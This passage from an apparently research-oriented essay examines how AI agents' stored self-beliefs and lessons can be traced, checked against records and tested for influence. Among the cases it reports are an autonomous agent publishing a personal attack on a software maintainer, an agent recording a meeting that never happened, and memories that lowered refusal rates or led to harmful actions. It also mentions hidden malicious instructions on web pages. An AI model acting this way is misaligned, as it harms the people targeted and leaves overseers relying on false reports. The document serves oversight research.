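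The finding means that a first-person sentence in the store may not be the agent's own conclusion. The author of a database skill could have written "I don't need approval when I have a backup", and the agent could have copied it into its memory without reviewing any migrations. An overseer who mistook the sentence for a reflection would search the migration records for its basis and find none.

### The MJ Rathbun case

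In February 2026, uncertainty about who had written an agent's self-description became public. The GitHub account crabby-rathbun, which belonged to an OpenClaw agent that called itself MJ Rathbun, had proposed a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal. Willison (2026) reported that the account replied with a link to a blog post attacking Shambaugh for prejudice.

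As an outsider, Shambaugh had to rely mostly on the account's public activity. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – Forensics and More Fallout* (Shambaugh, 2026) reports that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours into that period. He took this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. The agent's own comments were less useful. In one it mentioned guidance from its operator, but it also seemed to claim that it had deployed itself and given itself that guidance. Shambaugh asked whoever ran the agent to come forward, because "we need to see the history of its SOUL.md document".

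The operator came forward anonymously and published a SOUL.md, which *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – The Operator Came Forward* (Shambaugh, 2026) reproduces in full. The file opens by describing the agent as important and "a scientific programming God". Its "core truths" include instructions to have strong opinions, call things out and champion free speech. Another is "Don't stand down", followed by advice not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate you". The file also contains restraints, including "Charm over cruelty" and a rule against being "an asshole". It ends with OpenClaw's standard text inviting the agent to edit the file.

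According to the operator, the agent was an experiment in contributing to scientific software. It ran on its own virtual machine with models from several providers, and the operator supervised it with replies of five to ten words. When it mentioned a comment on one of its proposals, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. One sentence in the operator's statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the context suggests that a "not" is missing.

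The operator could not say when the lines about standing down and free speech had entered the file or changed. The statement named the agent's early time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as a possible influence. Fortune (2026) reported that a researcher at the security company Wiz had obtained credentials that would have let him pose as any agent on Moltbook. So even if the lines reflect something the agent picked up there, it could have come from another agent or from a person posing as one.

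Shambaugh gave 75% odds that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's direction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that there was no autonomous agent and a person was behind the post. Within the 75% case, he considered two histories of the file: the operator had written it largely as published, or the agent had gradually rewritten it. Lines with spelling mistakes, such as the one about the programming God, sounded to him like a person, and others sounded like a language model. He thought it most likely that the operator had supplied several lines and the agent had edited and added to them.

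These odds are one person's judgement, and he was the target of the attack. Much of the evidence also came from someone he could not identify. The agent had posted its own copy of SOUL.md, which matched the operator's except that it lacked the last few lines. The match is weak confirmation, because the operator could publish on the agent's blog. The agent said of the file, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me." The public had no activity logs beyond the account's actions on GitHub, so outsiders could not establish which version of the file the model received on the day it wrote the attack.

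### What the file and its history could have shown

Someone who read the disclosed file before the incident could easily have predicted an argument in the comments when a maintainer rejected the agent's code, because the file told the agent to treat itself as an expert, to push back, and to see opposition as possible bullying. It would have been much harder to foresee that the agent would research a volunteer's background and publish a 1,100-word attack on him. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. It had none of the elaborate tricks that people use to get around a model's safety training, and another writer he quotes called it "a very tame configuration".

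The reader would have learned more by reading the file alongside the agent's instructions and permissions. The operator had told the agent to blog frequently, respond to comments by itself, and manage its own scheduled tasks. A combative assistant can damage a stranger's reputation if it posts to its own blog without review, but is only a nuisance if all it can do is draft messages for its owner. SOUL.md contains nothing about the blog, the lack of review, or the model's trained tendencies.

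A version history would have helped most with the question the operator couldn't answer. If "Don't stand down" was in the file from the start, Shambaugh's theory of a combative setup becomes more likely. If it appeared after the visits to Moltbook, or after an earlier dispute with a maintainer, the agent's experience becomes a better explanation. The history would also have shown whether any restraints had disappeared from the file.

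Even then, the history might identify only the account that saved a change. If an operator asks an agent in a chat to add a line about free speech, the agent's account will save it. An investigator would also need the session transcripts to tell whether the operator requested the line or the agent added it on its own initiative. If the transcripts are complete, a line in the file that appears in none of the agent's recorded edits must have been added some other way, perhaps by the operator directly.

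A record of changes can prevent harm only if someone reads it in time. The file still included OpenClaw's standard request that the agent tell the user about every change, yet the operator didn't know when two of its most aggressive lines were added. The public evidence is consistent with the agent never reporting them, the operator ignoring the reports, or the operator having written the lines and forgotten or concealed it.

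### Vague sentences and hindsight

Many lines in the Rathbun file were too vague to support a definite forecast. "Push back when necessary" depends entirely on what the agent counts as necessary. Someone reading the rule against being an asshole in January would have thought it was a safeguard, but after the attack it looked like a joke. Written self-beliefs have the same problem. If the maintenance agent wrote "I take full ownership of the database", one engineer might expect it to be more careful with migrations and another to stop asking about them.

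After an incident, readers know which meaning turned out to matter, and the line looks more like a warning than it did before. What they don't see are the other agents with similar lines that never attacked anyone. Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose that one agent in a thousand publishes an attack on somebody in a given year, that 80% of those agents have a line about standing firm, and that 10% of all agents have one. The chance that an agent with such a line will publish an attack is then

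P(attack | line) = P(line | attack) × P(attack) / P(line) = 0.8 × 0.001 / 0.1 = 0.008

The line raises the estimated probability of an attack eightfold, so it is a warning sign. But an overseer who shut down every agent with that line would be wrong 124 times out of 125. Nobody has measured these rates for actual self-description files, so a reader can't say how alarming a given sentence is.

An overseer can limit hindsight bias by writing down a forecast when she first reads a line, before anything has gone wrong. For "I take full ownership of the database", an engineer might note that she expects the agent to keep asking before each migration, and that she will delete the line if it doesn't. The line is vague, but her note makes a specific prediction that she can check at the next migration. It also records how she understood the line at the time, which nobody can reliably reconstruct after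 the customer records are lost.

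## Whether the written beliefs match what happened

An overseer who has traced a sentence to one of the agent's own reflections still has to compare it with the episodic records to find out whether it is true. Where she should look depends on the kind of error she suspects. Researchers have measured some kinds of error much better than others. Most of their measurements concern lessons about tasks, which bear on self-beliefs because the same process produces both.

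### Four kinds of error

The maintenance agent's store could be wrong about the nine migrations in at least four ways:

| Error | What the agent might write | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "I have completed eight migrations." | The agent ran nine, and one destroyed customer data |
| Overgeneralisation | "I am reliable at all database work." | The agent has done migrations and no other database work |
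| Wrong cause | "The migration failed because the server was busy." | The plan deleted a column that another table still needed |
| Invention | "The engineer told me I could stop asking." | No engineer wrote this in any message |

Omissions are the hardest to notice, because every word that remains can be true. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* describes a gradual form called summarisation drift, in which an agent that keeps condensing its own summaries loses rare details first. In the survey's hypothetical example, an agent has 50 interactions a day and condenses its history at least three times in a week. By then it may have lost a first-day instruction never to call the production database directly. Ding and colleagues add that ordinary tests can miss the loss, since a summary may still score well on recall after dropping the one date or identifier that a later action needs.

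Overgeneralised lessons tend to pile up in a memory that software only adds to. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) lists them, along with duplicates, stale advice and contradictions, as what makes such a memory "rot".

### Why pass/fail feedback invites a wrong cause

Suppose an agent takes 30 actions and one of them ruins the task. Identifying it among 30 equally likely candidates takes about 4.9 bits of information (log₂ 30). A "pass" or "fail" verdict supplies at most one bit, so the agent has to get the rest from the record of its actions. If it misreads that record, it can still write a fluent explanation that sounds likely but may be wrong.

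More specific feedback leaves the agent less room for guessing. A unit test, which runs a piece of code on a known input, shows which input produced the wrong output. If the maintenance agent sees only "migration failed", there could be dozens of causes, but an error message that names the missing column narrows them to a few.

### Frozen memories in Reflexion

In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) looked for wrong diagnoses in the memories of Reflexion agents, which write an account of each failed attempt and read it before the next one. They call it memory confabulation when an agent stores a false account and keeps acting on it, even though the environment presents the correct task again at every attempt.

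For their main result they reused public logs from earlier Reflexion runs. In those runs gpt-3.5-turbo had up to 15 attempts at each of 134 tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Fifty of the tasks required at least one reflection. For each of these the researchers calculated a Reflection Repetition Rate:

RRR = |{*rᵢ* : *i* ≥ 1, and sim(*rᵢ*, *rⱼ*) ≥ 0.85 for some *j* < *i*}| / (|*M*| − 1)

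Here *M* is the set of reflections on one task, numbered from *r*₀, and sim measures the character-level similarity of two texts. If an agent writes five reflections and three of the last four nearly copy an earlier one, the rate is 3/4. The researchers called a memory frozen when the rate was at least 0.5, as it was for 16 of the 50 tasks.

They then found that none of the 121 reflections on those 16 tasks mentioned the object the task was about. In one task the agent had to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine, but all 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. In some other tasks the agent had the right destination but the wrong object.

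The tasks with frozen memories took an average of 7.6 attempts, against 1.5 for the others, and the rank correlation between the repetition rate and the number of attempts was 0.808. Part of that correlation comes from the formula itself, which compares each reflection with all the earlier ones. A longer series therefore has more chances to repeat itself, and harder tasks produce longer series. The rate also doesn't measure whether the reflections are true, so an agent that repeated a correct diagnosis would score as high as one that repeated a false one.

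Logs from other tests fit the explanation about feedback. In WebShop, a simulated online shop with pass/fail feedback, 55 of 67 tasks had frozen memories (82%). More than half of the reflections on those tasks described the mistake, for example "I clicked the wrong item", without identifying which requirement the item failed to meet. In HumanEval, a set of programming problems with unit tests, only 4 of 23 problems had frozen memories (17%). Shopping and programming also differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. The paper also reports 46% for a question-answering test, but that figure counts questions the agent never answered correctly, so it isn't comparable with the others.

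### Erasing the memories and repairing them

Agents might repeat themselves on some tasks simply because the tasks are hard. To test this, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks with gpt-3.5-turbo, erasing the memory before each of up to ten attempts. The agent solved two tasks on the first attempt, both of which involved examining an object under a lamp. The original logs listed seven and eight attempts for these two. The agent failed the other 14, and the researchers concluded that the model could not solve these whatever its memory contained.

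They also tried two repairs. In the simpler one, they prompted the agent to quote the failed step before explaining it and making a new plan. This produced the same two successes as erasing the memory.

The other repair used a short program to find failures by searching the log for actions that got the response "Nothing happens" and actions the agent kept repeating. The program added these to the prompt before the model wrote its reflection. With this change, 134 of 156 reflections (86%) named the correct object, the average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10, and the agent solved three of the 16 tasks. On the four frozen programming problems, a version of the same method solved two, as many as before.

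These results have several weaknesses. The new prompt also restated the task and asked the model to name exact objects, which could by itself explain much of the rise in correct mentions. The 0% baseline came from the old logs, and the researchers don't report a new run of ordinary Reflexion with gpt-3.5-turbo for comparison. They took each target object from the task's folder name, so matching logs to the wrong folders could also produce a 0%, although the reflections that name the right destination make a mismatch across all the logs less likely.

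Checking whether a reflection names the target object is also a rough test of accuracy. "I forgot to open the drawer first" might be a correct diagnosis even though it doesn't mention the target, and a reflection that mentions the mug can still be wrong about which step failed.

More seriously, the paper contradicts itself about whether the agent ever solved the frozen tasks. According to the text, the agent solved none of the 16 within ten attempts under ordinary Reflexion, and the results table gives a total of zero solved. Yet the same table lists between 2 and 14 attempts for each task, with 12 of the 16 figures below ten, and elsewhere the paper gives 7.6 as the average number of attempts needed to solve them. The listed figures add up to 121, exactly the number of reflections, as one would expect if the agent wrote one reflection after each failure and stopped when it succeeded.

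If the agent did solve the tasks, ordinary Reflexion outperformed the repair. The agent would then have solved the 14 tasks with memory that it failed without it, and the false reflections would have been harmless or even useful there. The two lamp tasks would still be evidence of harm, but there are only two of them, and the comparison is between new runs and old ones.

The most striking error may also be specific to an old model. When the researchers ran ordinary Reflexion on the 16 tasks with gpt-4o-mini, all 142 reflections named the correct object, but the agent still solved only two tasks. A new problem was that numbered plans from its reflections ended up in its actions, where the environment couldn't interpret them. The study gives good reason to check reflections against the log, but its 0% is a poor estimate of how often a current agent would mistake its task.

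### A chance failure and the lesson drawn from it

Newer models make subtler mistakes. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested whether eleven models current in October 2026 could learn sensibly from bad luck.

He created 256 situations in which an agent has a recurring job, such as sending invoices, and can use either of two tools. A log of 180 to 365 past runs per tool showed success rates of 80–93% for the better tool and 50–70% for the worse one. In a scripted previous run, an agent chose the better tool and it failed because of a temporary error. A model then wrote a lesson about that run, using the standard instruction from ReasoningBank, a published method for turning an agent's runs into reusable advice. A fresh session of the same model received the log, the result of the previous run and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

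If a tool has succeeded in 204 of 240 runs, one more failure should hardly matter, since it lowers the success rate only from 85% to 84.6%. But with the lesson in memory, the models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases, compared with 0.4% when the memory contained an irrelevant fact. Every observation about the tools in the lesson was already in the log.

The models included in the average differed widely. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool in 39.1% of cases with the lesson and 4.3% with the irrelevant fact. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose it in either condition. In one lesson, Claude Opus 5.5 accurately attributed the failure to bad luck, describing it as "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)".

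The effect also depended on whether the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. It was about 4 percentage points in the half of the logs with this statement and about 18 points in the rest. Without the statement, it could be reasonable to suspect that the tool had just developed a fault, so not every choice of the worse tool was a clear mistake.

Some of the damage came from applying sound advice too broadly. Nakayashiki prints three lessons that changed a model's choice. Each recommends switching tools after an error during a run, but the model that read it applied it to the first choice of the next run. He did not measure how often this happened.

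Two changes to the writing instruction lowered the rate of bad choices. One added three sentences asking the model to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand, and the rate fell to 7.5%. The other used the same instruction after both successes and failures and let the model say that nothing needed to change, and the rate fell to 3.1%. Neither made much difference for Mistral Large 4. An overseer who designs a reflection loop should at least give the agent a way to report that an episode has no lesson.

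Lucky successes were less of a problem. When the worse tool happened to succeed, models given the resulting lesson chose it again in 0.4% of cases, against 0.3% with an irrelevant fact. This result may not apply to the maintenance agent, whose overconfidence comes from successes, because Nakayashiki's models could consult hundreds of past runs and the maintenance agent has only nine. His experiment also used invented situations, one lesson at a time and a choice between two named tools. He measured how lessons affected choices and did not grade the lessons for accuracy.

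### The self-confirmation trap

An agent that made a mistake may also defend it when it reflects. In *Beyond Self-Reflection*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe an airline agent that tries to charge a reservation change to a travel certificate, which the rules forbid. When the system rejects the payment, the agent concludes that it took its steps in the wrong order, and stores advice to reorder them and try the forbidden payment again.

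The researchers call this the self-confirmation trap only when the rules or the feedback show that the agent did something wrong and the stored lesson recommends or justifies that same behaviour. An accurate note that the payment failed doesn't count, and neither does an error that first appears in the lesson.

Their remedy divides the work between several models:

1. Two different models each carry out the task twice, without seeing each other's work.
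2. A third model, which did not attempt the task, compares the four records with the rules and the feedback and proposes lessons.
3. The two models that did the task review each proposal separately, with all four records in front of them.
4. The software stores a lesson only if both reviewers approve it.

To test this, the team had three people label stored lessons from customer-service tasks for an online shop, without knowing which method had produced them. Traps made up 22% of the lessons when a single model reflected on its own work, 16% with ReasoningBank, 11% with a version of ReasoningBank that compares four attempts by the same model, and 5% with the divided procedure. In a separate test on selected cases, the original error recurred in half of the runs with a trap in memory and in 30% after the researchers removed the trap, so at least some of these lessons affected behaviour.

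The review stage improves accuracy but loses some correct lessons. Of every 100 proposed lessons, about 80 were correct. The two reviewers together approved 68, of which roughly 66 were correct and 2 were wrong, so they rejected about 18 of the 20 wrong lessons and 14 of the 80 correct ones. Keeping 68 at random would have left about 14 wrong lessons in the memory.

The published percentages also allow a rough check on whether the second reviewer added anything. One reviewer alone let through 40% of the wrong lessons, and the other let through 32%. If their mistakes were unrelated, about 13% of the wrong lessons (0.40 × 0.32) would get past both. The actual figure was 12%, so the two models did not tend to miss the same errors in this sample. The team doesn't report how many lessons the percentages rest on, so the close match between the expected and actual figures could be a coincidence.

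The reviewers in this procedure are not completely independent of the work they judge. They did not write the lessons, but they performed the tasks, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a reviewer may keep its original misconception. Different models can also share a misconception. The reviewers read existing records and don't test the advice, so they can unanimously approve a lesson that would fail in practice.

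A separate judge also needs records that show whether the work succeeded. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress? (2026)* compares agents' verdicts on their own work with those of a separate model that reads the transcript. The agents accepted all their own claims without checking them against the specification. The separate judge correctly rejected edits that achieved nothing on a task where the transcript showed whether the work had succeeded, but it accepted 40% of the changes that made the work worse on a task where the transcript didn't show this. If a migration silently damages a table, a second model that reads only the maintenance agent's transcript will probably miss the damage too.

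Labelling doubtful entries takes less work than reviewing them, but it may achieve little. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway (2026)* studies a store that an agent writes for itself and finds that marking entries changes outcomes only if the marks correlate with truth, which they did not in the system it tested. A warning such as "written by the agent" would help the maintenance agent only if entries with the warning were wrong more often than entries without it.

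### An invented meeting in Project Vend

Agents can also record events that never took place. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an instance of Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, that ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Claudius kept notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window.

On 31 March 2025, Claudius described discussing restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, which helped run the experiment. Nobody named Sarah worked there. When an employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another restocking service, and it later claimed to have signed its contract in person at the cartoon Simpsons' home address. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send many emails to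 Anthropic's security staff.

Claudius then noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its internal notes recorded a meeting that never happened, in which security staff explained that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was human. Claudius gave the employees this explanation and went back to running the shop.

In its note about the meeting, Claudius recorded a false belief about itself and gave a plausible but false source for it. The note explained Claudius's strange behaviour better than anything else on file, so an overseer who read only the notes might have looked for someone who had tampered with the agent. She could have found the truth by asking the security staff, or by looking for the meeting in records that Claudius hadn't written.

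Anthropic doesn't know what set off the episode or how the agent recovered. Part of the setup was misleading, since Claudius's instructions told it that it was using email when it was using Slack, a workplace chat service. This is a single incident with a model from early 2025, and Anthropic changed both the model and the setup for the shop's second phase. It shows that an agent can invent an event to explain itself, but not how often current agents do so.

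Some systems contain invented episodes by design. Ikeda and Ishikawa report that the self-narrative of Lita, the workplace companion, drew on generated episodes about everyday things like a washing machine and frozen dumplings. A statement about Lita could match its records perfectly and still describe something that never happened.

### What cited episodes can establish

Requiring an agent to cite episodes for each reflection works well against invented events if the agent can't write the records it cites. If the maintenance agent had to cite the message in which an engineer told it to stop asking, an overseer could look for the message and find that it didn't exist. Citing one of the agent's own notes would prove much less, since Claudius, for example, could have cited its note about the meeting.

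A citation helps less with causes. The record of the failed migration shows whether the server was busy, but the agent's claim that this caused the failure is still an inference. Dixit and colleagues ran a small test of the same idea with a simpler repair, which required the agent to quote the failed step. It avoided the harm from false reflections on the two lamp tasks but brought no further successes.

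Citations are weakest against omission and overgeneralisation, because a long enough history contains examples of almost anything. Suppose the rule requires three successful migrations before the agent may call itself reliable. An agent that succeeds only half the time would have at least three successes among nine attempts with a probability of

1 − (1 + 9 + 36) / 2⁹ ≈ 0.91

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would almost certainly have three successes to cite as well. Three genuine citations are therefore only about 1.1 times as likely to be available to the good agent as to the poor one. The poor agent could usually also cite three failures to support the opposite belief.

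A stricter rule would require the agent to state how many relevant cases there were and cite every one that counts against its conclusion. Software can often do the counting. For example, if the database keeps its own list of migrations, comparing the agent's count with that list would show if the agent had reported eight migrations when there were nine.

### How to check one self-belief

An engineer could check the sentence "I am reliable at database migrations and need not ask before running them" as follows.

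1. Split the sentence into separate claims. She can test the claim about reliability against the records. For the permission, she looks for the person who granted it, and if nobody did, she deletes that half however good the results are.

2. Define the terms before looking at any cases. She might decide that a successful migration is one that finished without data loss and without help, and that "reliable" means at least 95 successes in 100. Sentences about character need the most work at this stage. Ikeda and Ishikawa gave two people identical instructions for judging whether one of the agent's self-observations made another redundant, and the two could not agree consistently.

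3. List every relevant case, starting from a record that the agent can't edit, such as the database's own log of structural changes. If she started from the agent's notes or citations, she would inherit its omissions.

4. Search separately for counterexamples. She looks for the traces that trouble leaves behind, including restored backups, reversed changes, plans that an engineer edited, and customer complaints in the following weeks. A search for the word "failed" would miss a migration that silently damaged a table. Someone other than the agent should do this, and should try to prove the sentence wrong.

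5. Classify and count the cases. By her definition, seven of the nine migrations were successes. If the nine are typical of its future work, a standard 95% interval for its unaided success rate runs from about 40% to 97%. Nine cases are too few to show that it is reliable, even by a much lower standard than 95%.

6. Test any cause that the agent gives. If it blames a busy server for the failure, she checks whether the server was also busy during the successful migrations. Where the stakes justify it, she can repeat the failed migration on a copy of the database while the server is idle.

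7. Record the verdict and the list of cases. She might use four verdicts: supported, too broad, contradicted, or impossible to settle from the records. The last is the right one if, for instance, nobody kept the original plans and she can't tell which of them an engineer corrected.

If an agent has thousands of cases, the engineer needs to read a random sample of them at step 5. If she reads 60 cases and finds no failures, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of cases failed. She still needs the targeted search in step 4, because a single destroyed database among 2,000 jobs has only a 3% chance of appearing in a sample of 60.

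The maintenance agent's revised belief might read, "I have run nine migrations. Seven succeeded without help, an engineer corrected the plan for one, and one destroyed customer data."

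## Whether the written beliefs govern what the agent does

The maintenance agent could read its revised belief, which now includes the failure, and still start its tenth migration without asking. An engineer who read the same belief might expect it to ask first. The agent could also ask for an unrelated reason, such as a cautious habit from the model's training. The belief and the action would then match, and the engineer might wrongly conclude that editing the belief would change the action.

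### Changing the text and watching the behaviour

To find out whether a sentence affects what the agent does, the engineer can change only that sentence and compare the agent's behaviour. If the agent asks with probability *p* under the original sentence and *q* under the altered one, the behavioural influence of the change is *p* − *q*. She needs many runs to estimate this, because a model can respond differently to identical prompts. If the agent asks in 18 of 20 runs with the original sentence, then 17 of 20 with the altered one would be no sign of an influence, while 6 of 20 would be strong evidence of one.

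The result also depends on what the overseer replaces the written belief with. Deleting it shows whether the agent behaves differently without it, but any text in that position might have had the same effect. Substituting an irrelevant sentence of the same length tests whether the content matters, and substituting one with the opposite meaning tests whether the agent does what the text says.

### Agents that hardly reacted to changed summaries

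Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, ran tests of this kind on agents that reuse past experience while the model's weights stay fixed. They distinguish two kinds of stored text. Raw experience, a form of episodic record, is a step-by-step account of an earlier successful attempt. Condensed experience, a form of reflection, is a general lesson that a model has written after reviewing successes and failures.

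The researchers tested four frameworks. ExpeL collects records and lessons from practice tasks and then leaves its store unchanged. Dynamic Cheatsheet updates its store after every task. G-Memory keeps a shared store for a team of agents. ReasoningBank also updates its store as it goes, but gives the agent only lessons and no records. The nine test environments included four sets of knowledge questions, two kinds of mathematics problem, household chores in ALFWorld, and two tests of web use, WebShop and WebArena.

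The paper names six commercial models and seven sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, so the abstract's count of 13 models is correct. The description of the setup gives 10, which is probably left over from an earlier draft. Each framework ran with only some of the models.

The researchers changed the lessons in four ways:

| Change | What the agent received |
|---|---|
| Empty | The heading that introduces the lessons, with nothing under it |
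| Corrupt | The lessons with error codes in place of some words |
| Irrelevant | General remarks such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion" |
| Filler | Rows of meaningless symbols |

They also emptied the records, shuffled the steps within them, or swapped them for records of unrelated tasks.

Changing the records often sharply reduced the number of tasks the agents completed. With G-Memory and the largest Qwen3 model, the agents completed 105 of the 134 ALFWorld tasks (78.4%). They completed 64 when the researchers replaced the example records supplied in advance with irrelevant ones, but 104 when the researchers replaced the lessons with symbols. With GPT-5.2, the completion rate on the same tasks fell from 75.4% to 47.0% after the researchers shuffled the steps in records that the agents had collected themselves.

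The lessons might have mattered little because the agents also had the records to rely on. ReasoningBank allowed a test of this because it gave the agent no past experience except the lessons. On all four WebArena sites, Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse when the researchers removed the lessons. But replacing them with corrupted lessons, irrelevant remarks or even symbols barely hurt its performance, and sometimes slightly improved it. Some of the benefit therefore seems to have come from having a block of text in the prompt, whatever the text said.

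Across six Qwen3 models, success rose with model size, but the agents remained much more sensitive to changes in the records than to changes in the lessons. In ExpeL, the same model writes and uses the lessons, so the larger models probably had better lessons.

These tests could still have missed a modest influence. With ExpeL, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 53 on questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, and between 47 and 56 with the changed lessons. That test had 100 questions, so a score near 50 has a standard error of about 5 points, and a real effect of that size would be hard to tell from chance. The corruption was also mild in the example the paper prints, where most of the advice remains readable.

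The choice of measure matters more for an overseer. The researchers mainly recorded whether the agent succeeded, but an agent can change how it acts without changing how often it succeeds. If a lesson led the maintenance agent to stop asking before migrations, and the next migration still went well, this kind of test would show no effect.

### Three proposed causes

Zhao and colleagues first blame the lessons, which can be vague or wrong for the task. They examined WebArena tasks on which an agent succeeded without lessons and failed with them. Some agents pursued a goal that a lesson suggested instead of the user's goal. Others assumed that a page had the layout a lesson described, or drew a conclusion too early and skipped a check. Distraction from the user's goal accounted for 62–79% of these failures with Qwen3-32B and 19–45% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, depending on the site.

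In one case, a user asked how large a refund to expect for a cancelled order, including shipping. The agent recalled a lesson not to open an order's details when the total was already visible, and it reported $2,126.32. Without the lessons, it opened the details and gave the correct answer, $365.42.

That agent erred by following a lesson written in its memory. An average that barely changes can therefore hide lessons that help on some tasks and hurt on others, so an overseer who wants to know whether a particular lesson is dangerous needs to examine individual cases.

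The second proposed cause is how the model processes a long prompt. The researchers divided the prompt into the standing instructions, the lessons, the records and the agent's current attempt, then estimated how much each part contributed to the output. The method multiplies the model's attention to a piece of text by how sensitive its prediction is to that attention. The lessons scored low throughout the model's layers, the records scored moderately, and the current attempt dominated the later layers. However, to save computation, the researchers used a simpler approximation and applied it only to the prompt before the agent's final action. A lesson that had shaped the plan at the start could score low by then, because its effect would already be part of the current attempt.

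The third cause is that experience adds little on some tasks. Qwen3-32B with ExpeL scored 62 and 48 on two further sets of multi-step questions. Changing either the records or the lessons produced scores of 63–65 on the first set and 43–47 on the second. The model could apparently answer most of these questions from what it had learned in training.

The lessons in all of these experiments were about tasks. A typical one advised the agent to refine a search that kept returning unrelated results. The experiments therefore don't show how an agent would react to a changed sentence about itself. A belief about itself might have less influence than a task lesson if training has already settled how readily the model asks for help. It might also have more, because nothing on the screen during a migration would contradict "I need not ask," whereas a web page can show the agent that a lesson about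 the page's layout is wrong.

### Memories that made agents less safe

In other experiments, adding memory has greatly changed how agents behave. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied SE-Agent, which writes strategies for itself after reviewing its attempts at programming tasks. They ran it with the model Qwen3-Coder-480B for three rounds on a standard set of software bugs, then asked it for harmful code, with and without the strategies in its context. They also tried adding an instruction to treat the memories as "for reference only" and decide independently.

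| Condition | Requests refused | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| With strategies | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| With strategies and the added instruction | 66.9% | 13.1% |

With the strategies in context, the agent neither refused the remaining 25% of requests nor produced working harmful code for them. The added instruction restored only part of the lost safety, but its effect shows that a few words can affect how the agent uses everything else in its memory.

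The same researchers also tested episodic memories, using the storage method of a system called AgentNet. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each contained past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. In one case, reassurance had earned good feedback in the past, and the agent told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. In more than 60% of the cases, models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose actions that had earned good feedback but harmed the user or the business. None of the models did so without the memories.

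Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, repeated the AgentNet test with 11 newer models. They report the share of unsafe responses, which they call the attack success rate although nobody attacks the agent, and they give no refusal rates. Averaging their figures across the models gives:

| Area | No memory | With memory | With memory and a safety prompt |
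|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

GPT-5.2 went from 0% to 100% in customer service and stayed at 0% in finance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe response in any area, with or without memory.

The replication extends the finding to newer models, but it is not independent, since both studies come from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, share several researchers, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge. Each area also appears to have had only ten cases, so one response moves a model's percentage by 10 points. The researchers built the cases around misleading feedback, so the rates don't show how often an agent would collect such memories in ordinary work.

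Liu and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to self-beliefs. They let OpenClaw agents use Moltbook for 48 hours and edit their own SOUL.md files. They then tested agents running on four models against 30 web pages with hidden malicious instructions. Each agent faced the pages first with its initial file and then with a file that one of the Moltbook agents had rewritten. The number of successful attacks fell from 16 to 10 for Qwen3-32B, from 7 to 4 for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 11 to 10 for a larger Qwen3 model, and from 1 to 0 for MiniMax-M2.1.

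Here the researchers changed a self-description and the agents became somewhat safer, perhaps because much of the popular discussion on Moltbook was about security. All four differences went the same way, but none is large enough on its own to rule out chance. The researchers swapped a whole file, so the result can't show which sentences helped or whether those sentences were about the agent.

### Why memory mattered in some tests and not in others

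The type of memory explains part of the contrast. AgentNet supplied past actions with their feedback, and Zhao and colleagues also found that agents rely heavily on records of particular attempts. But SE-Agent stored written strategies, which are much closer to the lessons agents seemed to disregard.

The type of task may explain more. An agent that navigates a website gets new information at every step, which can outweigh a vague lesson. An agent often decides whether to refuse a request just once, at the start, with little new information to correct it. The safety tests also measured that decision directly, while Zhao and colleagues measured whether a long series of actions ended in success.

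Another possibility is that the collection as a whole affects the agent more than any sentence in it. Shao and colleagues compared SE-Agent with all of its strategies to SE-Agent with none. ReasoningBank also showed a difference in that comparison, but replacing its lessons with symbols made almost no difference. A long passage of programming advice might make a harmful request look like another programming job, whatever the individual strategies recommend.

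Researchers could test this by giving SE-Agent irrelevant text or symbols as long as its memory. If it still refused only about half of the harmful requests, an overseer would gain little from correcting individual strategies and should instead shorten the memory or leave it out of sensitive tasks. If refusals returned to 99%, she would have reason to look for the harmful content in the memory.

Repetition within a store can also hide a sentence's influence. Suppose the maintenance agent's store contains both "I need not ask before migrations" and "Engineers always approve my plans", and either one is enough to stop it asking. Deleting only one changes nothing, because the other remains. An engineer who tested them one at a time would measure zero influence for each, though deleting both would make the agent ask again. She therefore needs to test groups of related sentences as well as single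 ones.

### ReplayLens and the parts of a record

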